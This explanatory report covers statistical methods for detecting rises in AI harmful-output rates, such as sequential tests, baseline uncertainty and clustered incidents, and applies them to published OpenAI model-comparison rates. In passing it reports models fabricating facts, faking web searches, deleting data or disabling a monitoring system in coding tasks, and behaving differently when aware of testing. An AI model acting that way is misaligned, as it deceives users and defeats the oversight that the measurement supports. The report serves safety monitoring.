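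The physicists' five-standard-deviation threshold grew out of this problem. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, so physicists should expect several four-standard-deviation flukes annually. He added that a smaller fluctuation could easily grow into one of those, and that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". Around that time a program called GAME hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no signal. The first physicist to try it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own. The same test would be easy to build for incident charts.

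When a dashboard is used only to decide what to investigate, trying to avoid every false alarm may be too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most k/N times the chosen level, where k is its position, and flags everything up to that point. Suppose 20 categories have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.05. At a 5% level, the limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags three categories, while Bonferroni flags only the first. Grosso and colleagues recommend this kind of control for screening, followed by a stricter test on new data before anyone announces a finding.

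Machine learning makes the number of looks harder to count. If a developer asks a model to read thousands of logs and report any unusual cluster, nobody can list all the clusters it might have reported. Grosso and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in particle physics, where a flexible model can fit a fluctuation of any shape anywhere in the data. One remedy they describe is a permutation test. For incident logs, the developer would repeatedly shuffle the dates and rerun the entire search to find out how often it produces an equally striking cluster. The shuffling is valid only if the dates are interchangeable when nothing has changed, so the developer would first have to account for growth in use.

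### Checking the total every month

Even with one category and a fixed start date, a developer who keeps checking has several chances of a false alarm. Suppose the known baseline is one incident a month, and at the end of each month the developer applies the exact Poisson test to all incidents since the update. A single check after twelve months would have a 3.7% chance of a false alarm. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.8% after three months, 7.8% after six and 11.4% after twelve.

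The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with twelve independent looks, because each total includes the previous months' incidents, but it keeps rising for as long as the checks continue. As Lindon and Malek (2020) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, someone who keeps collecting data until an ordinary test rejects the null hypothesis will eventually get a rejection, even if the hypothesis is true. In one set of their simulations, repeated chi-square tests gave 654 false alarms, compared with 37 for a test designed for continuous checking.

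Software engineers call the practice "peeking". Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how it happened at Netflix. Before a full release, engineers run a canary test, in which they give the new version to a small random group of users and compare it with the old version. The company's system used statistical tests that are valid only if run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch faults early. Waiting for a planned end date leaves users exposed to a fault that may already be obvious.

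Physicists have worried less about repeated checks. The largest significance seen so far grows extremely slowly with the amount of data, roughly as √(2 ln ln N) for N observations, so chance fluctuations are still unlikely to reach a threshold of five standard deviations. At a 5% threshold, however, a year of monthly checks triples the false-alarm rate.

The simplest solution is to plan a few checks and divide the 5% false-alarm rate between them. With three checks, after one, three and six months, each can use a cutoff of 1.67%. The alarm counts are then 5, 8 and 13 incidents, compared with 4, 7 and 11 if only one check were made, at one of those times. Clinical trials use more efficient versions of this idea, called group sequential tests, and "alpha-spending" rules that divide the permitted false-alarm rate over time.

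### The sequential test used for vaccines

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink receives health records every week and tries to find rare side effects quickly. Its main tool is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues developed from Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds for it.

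Let μ be the number of incidents expected so far at the old rate, and n the number observed. The test statistic, a log likelihood ratio (LLR), is half the square of the Poisson likelihood Z:

LLR = n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)

This test differs from the earlier one only in its threshold. The user chooses a maximum length of surveillance, T, measured in incidents expected at the old rate, and sets the threshold so that the chance of crossing it at any point before T is 5% if the rate has not changed. With a baseline of one incident a month, T is the number of months.

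A single incident can raise an alarm if it comes early enough. In a year of surveillance with one incident expected per month, an incident in the first eight hours would be enough. Users can prevent such alarms by requiring a minimum number of incidents. The table converts Kulldorff and Silva's thresholds to Z for no minimum and for a minimum of three. For comparison, a single test at 5% uses Z = 1.645.

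| T (expected incidents) | LLR threshold, no minimum | As Z | LLR threshold, at least three incidents | As Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 2.80 | 2.37 |
| 12 | 3.51 | 2.65 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.32 | 2.94 | 4.16 | 2.88 |

Watching until a thousand incidents are expected, instead of one, raises the threshold by only about half a standard deviation if there is no minimum.

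If we treat the running case's baseline as known, its LLR at the end of the month is 4 ln 4 − 3 = 2.55. When an alarm requires at least three incidents, this LLR is high enough to raise one if the developer planned to watch for one month, but not if they planned to watch for twelve. The developer therefore has to choose T before the first incident. Under the twelve-month plan, four incidents raise an alarm only if the fourth arrives within about 25 days, because fewer incidents are expected by then.

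Requiring a minimum number of incidents before an alarm often speeds up detection, because excluding alarms based on one or two early incidents allows a lower threshold for the rest of the period. For a doubled rate and T = 20, requiring three incidents raises the probability of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average time to an alarm from 6.96 to 6.62 expected incidents. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum between three and six.

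Vaccine programmes also face late and changing data. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, the monthly tests scale the expected count down to the fraction of cases that should have been reported by then. Without that adjustment, recent counts would look low because some reports had not yet arrived. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that sequential methods generally assume that the data used in earlier checks stay the same. An AI developer who reclassifies last month's harmful outputs after a review breaks that assumption.

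An alarm from these systems needs follow-up before it can support a conclusion. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of US children, tested 15 health outcomes every month against historical rates. It describes this comparison as rapid screening with limited control for other differences between the groups. Comparing a new model's incident rate with last year's has the same weakness, because the users and their questions may have changed.

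### When the baseline is an estimate

The Poisson version of MaxSPRT assumes that the background rate is "known with certainty" (*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*). A rate estimated from five earlier incidents doesn't meet that assumption, and *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns against treating such an estimate as the true value.

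Lingling Li and Kulldorff developed a conditional version, CMaxSPRT, for this case. Its statistic is half the square of the Li–Ma Z, so it includes the chance variation in the earlier count. For the running case it is 1.90, compared with 2.55 when the baseline is known. The threshold depends on the number of earlier incidents and on how long the surveillance will last, so the thresholds in the table above don't apply. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives exact thresholds, detection probabilities and expected times to an alarm. CRAN's free R package *Sequential* (2026) has functions for both the known-baseline and conditional versions.

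### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

MaxSPRT needs a maximum length. Another family of tests has no planned end and no schedule of checks. The simplest one measures the evidence for one particular rise, such as a tripling. If the baseline is known and μ incidents were expected so far, the likelihood ratio for n incidents is

E = 3ⁿ e^(−2μ)

The evidence starts at 1, triples with each incident, and decays between incidents. If one incident is expected per month, a month with none multiplies the evidence by e^(−2), reducing it to about 14% of its previous value.

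If the rate has not changed, these gains and losses balance on average. In a very short time in which the expected number of incidents is d, an incident occurs with probability d and multiplies the evidence by 3. Otherwise, the evidence falls by a fraction 2d. Ignoring terms in d², the average multiplier is 3d + (1 − d)(1 − 2d) = 1. The evidence therefore behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Jean Ville published an inequality in 1939 that limits such a gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to at most one in twenty. A developer can therefore check after every conversation and raise an alarm when E reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

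For the running case, E = 3⁴ × e^(−2) = 11, which is below the threshold of 20. The corresponding p-value is 0.09 if E was never higher during the month. A fifth incident before the end of the month would bring E to 33. Four incidents would have been enough to reach 20 if the fourth had occurred within the first 21 days.

The formula comes from the more general test in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024). The rate can vary with the time of day or the season, as long as μ is the correct total of expected incidents. The test therefore suits a model whose use is growing, if the developer has good exposure figures.

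A test designed for a tripling is poor at finding smaller rises. If the rate has tripled, the logarithm of E grows by an average of 3 ln 3 − 2 = 1.30 a month and takes about 2.3 months to reach ln 20, plus a little because E jumps past the threshold. If the rate has only doubled, the logarithm grows by an average of 0.20 a month and takes about 15 months. If the rate has risen by less than 82%, the logarithm falls on average and the test may never raise an alarm. A test designed for a doubling would find a doubling in about eight months.

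Lindon and Kallus avoid choosing one size by averaging the evidence over many possible rates. The average is still a fair bet, and it eventually detects any lasting change in the average rate, however small. But it detects large rises more slowly. When the weighting parameter φ in their formula is set to 1, the evidence in the running case is only 2.0, partly because the average also includes falls in the rate. Reaching 20 would take seven incidents in the first month.

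Evidence can be averaged across categories in the same way. If the weights are fixed in advance, the average over 20 categories is valid however the categories are related. But if the weights are equal and only one category has got worse, that category's evidence has to reach nearly 400 for the average to reach 20.

### Running both versions at once

A developer who doesn't know the baseline or the exact amount of use can run the old and new models simultaneously and randomly assign users to one of them. If half the traffic goes to each and the models have the same incident rate, the next incident is equally likely to come from either. A busy week or a burst of risky questions affects both models, so it doesn't change that probability. Lindon and Malek prove this for Poisson processes whose rates vary over time in the same way.

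The analyst can then ignore time and look only at the sequence of incidents. If the new model's rate has tripled, three-quarters of incidents will come from it. Each incident from the new model therefore multiplies the evidence for a tripling by 1.5, and each from the old model multiplies it by 0.5. Reaching 20 takes eight incidents from the new model with none from the old, whereas a single planned binomial test needs five.

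This design needs many more incidents than a test against a known baseline does. If the rate has tripled, the developer should expect about 23 incidents across the two models before an alarm. At one incident a month from the old model and three from the new, that would take almost six months, compared with the 2.3 months above. However, this design does not depend on usage estimates or on last year's users being similar to this year's.

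Lindon and Malek describe a streaming company that used such a test to find a bug affecting about 60% of devices in less than a second. The company was counting successful video starts, which are very frequent. Lindon and Kallus describe a rewrite that was meant to speed up playback but caused crashes, and a rise in customer support calls revealed the difference almost immediately. An AI developer could expect similar speed for common failures such as refusals or error messages, but not for a harm that occurs once a month.

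If the rate hasn't changed, a test of this kind has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm, so without a second stopping rule it could run forever. Lindon and colleagues also end their canary test once the data show that any remaining difference is too small to matter in practice.

### The cost in delay and missed rises

The next table shows how many incidents since the update are needed to raise an alarm by the end of each period, given a known baseline of one a month. The single test is valid for only one of the four periods, which must be chosen in advance. The other three rules allow continuous checking, so they may raise an alarm before the period ends.

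| Rule | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Poisson test, run once | 4 | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| MaxSPRT, planned for 12 months, at least three incidents | 5 | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Evidence for a tripled rate | 5 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| Evidence averaged over many rates (φ = 1) | 7 | 11 | 16 | 25 |

In this table, continuous checking requires between one and six extra incidents to signal a rise. How many more rises it misses depends on the size of the rise. If the rate has doubled and the developer watches for ten months, a single exact test at the end detects the rise 84% of the time. MaxSPRT with a minimum of three incidents detects it 73% of the time, but its alarms come after about four months on average. If the rate has tripled and the developer watches for five months, the single test detects the rise 93% of the time and MaxSPRT 90.5%, with MaxSPRT's alarms coming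 after 1.7 months on average.

Over very short periods, continuous checking can detect an increase more often than a single test. For a tripled rate and one month of surveillance, MaxSPRT with a minimum of three incidents detects the increase 47% of the time, compared with 35% for the single exact test. The single test has a false-alarm rate of only 1.9%, although 5% is permitted, while MaxSPRT's is exactly 5%. MaxSPRT also uses the arrival times, so it can raise an alarm at three incidents if they come early enough.

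Kulldorff and Silva argue that vaccine monitoring should give priority to power and speed over a short surveillance period, because extending surveillance is inexpensive and a late alarm leaves more people exposed. The same reasoning seems to apply to a deployed model. Extending planned MaxSPRT surveillance from ten to twenty months raises the chance of detecting a doubled incident rate from 73% to 94%. The longer plan requires a slightly higher threshold, and its alarms take 6.6 months on average instead of 4.1, mainly because it also catches rises that the shorter plan would have missed.

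## Harmful-output rates in ChatGPT traffic before and after model changes

In June 2026, OpenAI published the rates of 20 kinds of bad output in real ChatGPT traffic for four successive models. The samples contain hundreds of thousands of conversations, and the more common kinds of bad output appear hundreds of times. The choice of formula matters even with counts this large, because OpenAI's published sample of the old model's conversations is smaller than its sample of the new model's.

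### How OpenAI measured the rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tests a method for forecasting how often a new model will give bad replies. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, they grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the share of bad ones with the forecast. The grades of real replies can also show whether the rate has risen from one model to the next.

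The study covers the "Thinking" versions of four models, which reason at length before answering. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2.

| Model | Conversations from | Approximate sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

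Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. The grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking, which reads each conversation and labels only the final reply. An incident is therefore one reply that the grader labels as bad, whether or not the label is correct.

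Sampling removes one of the difficulties from the first section. If ChatGPT use doubles, the number of bad replies may double too, but the number in a sample of 200,000 stays about the same. The exposure is the number of graded replies, which OpenAI knows exactly. The rates can still change if people ask for different things. The study also leaves out business accounts, OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A rise confined to any of those groups would not appear in these rates.

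### The preregistration and its amendments

The researchers filed a public plan, or preregistration, on March 6, 2026. It fixed the 20 categories, the forecasts, the statistical tests and the measurement window, which ran from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release.

The team amended the plan on April 20, after the release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. The amendment changed the forecasts but not the categories, window or tests. The team first looked at the results the next day, so it revised the forecasts without knowing the outcome.

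The team made two more corrections after seeing the results. One fixed a programming error in a competing forecasting method, and the other fixed GPT-5.2's rate for "fabricated facts", meaning replies that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. The plan listed this rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error would have made a 20% rise look like one of more than 300%. With the published sample sizes, it would have raised the Li–Ma significance from 3.9 to 21.6, a bigger change than any choice between two-count formulas would make.

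### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of category and model. The median error was a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where a disallowed-content rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had already caused failures, got it right in 7 of them.

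For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). They beat estimates from the older test (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the rival method after seeing the outcome.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. A developer who used the forecast as the baseline would have expected about 12 incidents in the new sample and found about 246, an apparent twentyfold rise. GPT-5.2's actual rate was 11.0, so the real rise was about threefold. Most of the apparent rise would have come from an error in the simulation, which a significance formula cannot detect if it treats the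 forecast as correct.

### How rare a behaviour the samples can detect

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would have no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000 (0.00286%). They assumed that their automated search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000. However, ten in 700,000 is 1.43 per 100,000, half the threshold they calculated.

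The difference allows for chance. A behaviour with a true rate of 1.43 would appear ten times on average, but fewer than ten times in 46% of samples. At 2.86, the average is 20 and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new behaviour and allowed for up to ten of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%.

The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. How reassuring this is depends on whether the search catches every behaviour with ten or more examples, and there is little evidence that it does. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new misalignment available to test it on, and it was fairly common.

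OpenAI also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. The rate has to be three times as high for a 95% chance of at least one. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, do the same calculation for samples of 100,000 and get a rate of roughly 0.003%. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

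### Extremism: nine standard deviations or two

The study tests forecasts, not whether real rates rose between models. So the significance figures below for GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.4 are this report's own calculations, not OpenAI's. They apply the formulas from the earlier sections to the rates OpenAI published.

Extremism (praise, propaganda, recruitment or assistance for extremist causes) had the largest proportional rise of the 20 categories, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. The paper doesn't give counts, but with samples of 200,000 and 700,000 these rates imply about 2 and 32 incidents. The exposure ratio τ is 2/7, so if the rate hadn't changed, we would expect seven incidents in the new sample, and the excess is 25.

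| Calculation | Z | p |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 9.4 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Poisson likelihood formula, b fixed at 7 | 6.9 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exact Poisson test, b fixed at 7 | 6.8 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Li–Ma formula | 2.6 | 0.004 |
| Conditional binomial test | 2.3 | 0.011 |

Two incidents are very weak evidence about the old rate, but the first three calculations treat the expected count of seven as known, which makes chance look practically impossible. If GPT-5.2's true rate was 3.1 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would still contain two or fewer incidents about 5% of the time. The expected number in the new sample would then be 22 instead of seven, and 32 would be much less surprising.

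The exact Poisson test is no real improvement on the simple ratio here, because most of the error comes from ignoring that uncertainty.

Extremism is also the worst of 20 categories, so its binomial p-value should be corrected for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction raises it from 0.011 to 0.22. If the smaller sample has two incidents, the larger one must have 25 for the binomial test to reach significance at the 5% level, or 40 with the correction. With the simple ratio, 12 are enough.

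The figures OpenAI published before releasing GPT-5.4 illustrate a baseline of zero incidents. The safety report, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), lists 100.0000% of GPT-5.2's replies as free of extremism, against 99.9991% of GPT-5.4's simulated replies. The card gives no counts, but its percentages for all 11 disallowed-content categories fit whole numbers of incidents in samples of about 55,430 replies for GPT-5.2 and 218,700 for GPT-5.4. On that reading, GPT-5.2 had no extremism incidents and GPT-5.4 had two. The ratio of the two rates is undefined because the baseline is zero. The binomial p-value is 0.64, because each incident would have an 80% chance of falling in the larger sample if the rates were equal.

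### How large was the baseline sample?

The extremism result depends heavily on the figure of 200,000 conversations, and the paper's own rates give reason to doubt that figure. The paper reports a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5, but one incident in 200,000 conversations would be a rate of 0.5, and no incidents would be 0. A rate that rounds to 0.1 requires at least 670,000 conversations. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 doesn't fit exactly either, since one incident would give 0.5 and two would give 1.0.

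The paper's adjusted rates also imply a GPT-5.2 sample of more than 500,000 conversations, if they come from the same conversations as the unadjusted rates. Before comparing rates, Williams and colleagues add half an incident to each count so that a count of zero doesn't produce an infinite ratio. In a sample of 200,000, this would add 0.25 per 100,000, but the adjusted GPT-5.2 rates for disallowed content are at most 0.1 above the unadjusted ones. In four of the nine categories reported both ways, the two rates are identical to one decimal place. The paper's measurements of whether models recognise tests also use about 300,000 real GPT-5.2 conversations, more than the total it lists for that model.

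Sheahan and Carroll, who use the same production rates, describe the samples as "at least on the order of 200,000 conversations per model", so the listed sample sizes may be minimums.

In the next table, only the size of the GPT-5.2 sample changes. The old rate stays at about 0.8 per 100,000, and the new count stays at 32 in 700,000.

| GPT-5.2 sample | Incidents | Simple ratio | Li–Ma | Binomial | Binomial p × 20 |
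|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 500,000 | 4 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.00001 |

Chance is a reasonable explanation for the rise in the worst of 20 categories if the published sample size is right, but not if the sample was half a million conversations, even after the correction. Rounding errors in the paper suggest the larger sample, so the extremism rate in the traffic probably did rise. If OpenAI had published the two counts and two sample sizes for each category, readers could have run the right test in a spreadsheet instead of inferring the sample size from rounding errors.

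### Harassment: hundreds of incidents and still no clear rise

Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4 incidents per 100,000, with about 112 incidents in the old sample and 444 in the new one. At the old rate, the new sample would contain 392, so the excess is 52. The simple ratio is 2.6 (p = 0.004), which passes a 1% cutoff. The Li–Ma formula gives 1.2 (p = 0.12) and the binomial test gives 1.1 (p = 0.13), so neither is close to passing a 5% cutoff.

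The whole difference comes from uncertainty in the baseline. The old count, scaled up to the larger sample, has a standard deviation of about 37, compared with about 20 for the new count. Small counts are not the problem here, since the Poisson likelihood formula with a fixed baseline also gives 2.6.

With τ = 2/7, the correction factor for an estimated baseline, √(1 + 1/τ), is 2.12, so every simple ratio for large counts in this comparison is about twice what it should be. Grading another 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would shrink τ to 1/7 and increase the factor. The Li–Ma significance would improve only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the older sample.

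Grading more of GPT-5.2's conversations would help more, if OpenAI still has them. With 500,000 graded and the same rate of harmful outputs, the Li–Ma significance would be 1.64, almost exactly at the 5% threshold. Dividing the existing total of 900,000 equally between the two models would give about 1.4. A developer with a limited grading budget can detect a rise most easily by grading roughly equal samples, unless it already has a long record for the old model.

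### The other categories

Thirteen of the 20 rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. The table shows seven of the remaining increases and uses the published sample sizes.

| Category | Per 100,000, old → new | Approximate counts | Simple ratio | Li–Ma | Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 → 35.2 | 22, 246 | 19.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 → 32.1 | 25, 225 | 14.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
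| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 36, 273 | 13.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 → 322.3 | 535, 2,256 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 177, 771 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 14, 86 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 → 13.7 | 23, 96 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

At the 5% level, the simple ratio shows a significant rise in 11 of the 13 categories, and the binomial test shows one in eight. The results differ for harassment, violence, and replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs. With the stricter cutoff for 20 categories, the ratio shows a significant rise in eight categories and the binomial test in five. The results then differ for extremism and the two categories of sexual content. The choice of formula therefore changes the result for six of the 13 categories, three at each cutoff.

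A larger GPT-5.2 sample would reduce the disagreement between the tests. With 500,000 conversations, extremism and sexual content would also pass the binomial test at the stricter cutoff. These tests all assume that incidents are independent, but Williams and colleagues found that many rates vary considerably from week to week under a single model, so chance differences are larger than any of the formulas allow for.

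### Did the model change, or the conversations?

Even if the harmful-output rate in real traffic clearly rises, the new model may not be the cause. The GPT-5.2 sample covers the winter holidays and ends on January 31. The GPT-5.4 sample starts nearly six weeks later, when people may have been asking for different things.

Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period and to conversations from GPT-5.4's own period. The rates differed by a factor of up to about 2.5, even though the model and the simulation method were the same. Some of that difference could be chance in the rarest categories, but a shift in conversations could plausibly account for many of the smaller rises in the table.

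In simulations on the same older conversations, GPT-5.2 had an extremism rate of 0.8 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 1.3. GPT-5.4's real rate was 4.6, so most of the rise didn't appear in the simulations. Either the conversations had changed or the simulation failed to reproduce how GPT-5.4 behaves in ChatGPT. For harassment, the simulated rate fell slightly, from 37.6 to 36.5, while the real rate rose.

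Comparing two simulations on the same conversations removes the difference in traffic and partly cancels errors in the simulation. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, with simulated replies from GPT-5.5. It uses a two-sided Fisher exact test, which takes the total number of incidents as given, as the conditional binomial test does. For rare incidents, the two tests are practically the same. Among disallowed content, the test flags a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad replies on mental health. It also flags falls in two deceptive behaviours.

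The cutoff is 0.1, with no correction for the number of categories. Even if nothing had changed, about one category in ten could be flagged, so with around 20 categories, up to two of the four changes might be false alarms.

The same card has a simple formula for whether a simulated rate differs from a real one by more than chance. It combines the two counts into an "effective" count:

k = 1 / (1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

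The logarithm of the ratio of the rates then has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, so the significance is the logarithm of the ratio times √k. This formula works for any two samples unless either count is zero. For extremism, counts of 2 and 32 give an effective count of only 1.9, because the smaller count mostly determines it. The ratio of the rates is 4.6, so the significance is 2.1, slightly below the binomial test's 2.3. The formula gives 1.2 for harassment and 2.1 for the running case. It is almost as easy to use as the simple ratio and far more accurate when the baseline is a small count.

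### Two published counts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts for two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had both models redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 flags and Astra received 34.

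With equal exposures, the binomial test gives p = 0.0001, or 3.7 standard deviations, whichever model is the baseline. For the drop from 73 to 34, the simple ratio gives 4.6 standard deviations with Sol as the baseline, but 6.7 with Astra as the baseline.

The binomial test ignores that both models did the same tasks. If both models tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, the evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger than 3.7. But in 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness might have made Astra behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

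### Rates from different reports

Testing the rates from successive system cards for a trend can mislead. In March 2026, the GPT-5.4 card put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 55.9 per 100,000. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 for GPT-5.5. In July, the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In samples of this size, that last drop would be highly significant under any formula.

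Most of the drop in harassment from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measured it, not in how the model behaved. The July card compares GPT-5.6 Sol directly with GPT-5.5, using the same method for both, and harassment is not among the significant changes. The card also says that OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier forecasts. To find out whether a rate has changed across such a revision, a developer has to regrade a sample of the old conversations with the new method.

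## Incidents that cluster and detectors that make mistakes

The tests so far assume that incidents occur independently and that every recorded incident is real. But one user can cause several incidents in an evening, and a grader can flag a harmless reply or miss a harmful one. Clusters make large rises by chance more common than the formulas imply, while grading errors can hide a real rise or make the rate appear to rise when it hasn't.

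### How clusters inflate the variance

A user who finds a prompt that works may use it repeatedly. A jailbreak posted on a forum can spread to thousands of people, and a faulty update that disables a safety filter affects everyone until the developer reverses it. If we call all the incidents from one cause an episode, the number of episodes may follow a Poisson distribution even when the number of incidents does not.

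Suppose episodes are independent, and a month has on average μₖ episodes with k incidents each. The number of these episodes is a Poisson count, so its mean and variance are both μₖ. Multiplying a count by k multiplies its mean by k and its variance by k², so these episodes add kμₖ to the expected number of incidents and k²μₖ to the variance. Summing over all sizes and dividing the variance by the mean gives the variance inflation:

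D = Σ k²μₖ / Σ kμₖ = mean squared episode size / mean episode size

If every episode has one incident, D is 1 and the count is Poisson. A few large episodes can raise D a lot because it depends on the square of episode size. If nine episodes in ten have one incident and the tenth has eleven, the mean size is 2, the mean squared size is 13, and D is 6.5. A month with 20 expected incidents then has a standard deviation of 11.4, instead of the 4.5 it would have if the count were Poisson.

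Clusters multiply the standard deviation of the excess by √D, so dividing Z by √D approximately corrects for them. With D = 6.5, an excess of three standard deviations falls to 1.2. For the Li–Ma formula, this is the same as dividing both counts by D, so 20 incidents provide about as much information as three independent ones. Survey statisticians call this reduced count an effective sample size, (Σx)²/Σx², where x is the size of each episode. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression at Pinterest, with the weights of sampled items in place of episode sizes.

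Random sampling breaks up most clusters. If a developer grades a random fraction g of all conversations, the inflation falls from D to 1 + g(D − 1). Sampling one conversation in a thousand reduces a D of 50 to about 1.05, because two incidents from the same user rarely both end up in the sample. Incident counts from a random sample of traffic are therefore much closer to Poisson than counts of user complaints. But a jailbreak used 10,000 times would still put about ten incidents in the sample.

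### The running case by user

Suppose two users caused the four new incidents in the running case, two each, and five different users caused the five earlier ones. Counting users instead of incidents gives two in the new month and five before it. The binomial p-value is then

p = 1 − (5/6)⁷ − 7(1/6)(5/6)⁶ = 0.33

compared with 0.048 for nine independent incidents. If three users had caused the new incidents, it would be 0.13.

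Another option is to count incidents but keep each user's incidents together. Each of the seven users' groups of incidents then has a one-in-six chance of falling in the final month, and the probability that the final month contains at least four incidents is 0.085. The √D correction gives nearly the same answer. The mean squared group size is 13/7 and the mean group size is 9/7, so D is 1.44 and Z falls from 1.66 to 1.38.

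| Treatment of the running case | p |
|---|---|
| Nine independent incidents | 0.048 |
| Z divided by √D | 0.084 |
| Incidents counted, each user's kept together | 0.085 |
| Users counted | 0.33 |

The close agreement between the middle two rows is partly luck. If one user had caused three of the new incidents and the other user one, the values in those rows would be 0.099 and 0.12.

The value in the last row is much higher because that row tests a different hypothesis, that more users than before are causing incidents. Two users in a month when one is expected is unremarkable. But an update might also make a successful attack easier to repeat, and counting users would not detect the resulting rise in incidents per user. A developer who cares about total harm should count incidents and group them by user. With either method, the running case is no longer significant at the 5% level, which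 the developer could discover by identifying the users behind four conversations.

Grouping incidents by cause can hide the effect that the test is meant to detect. If the update disabled a safety filter and a thousand people received harmful replies, counting those replies as one episode would hide the increase the update caused. It makes sense to group incidents whose common cause, such as a determined user, could just as easily have occurred before the update.

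### When the rate drifts

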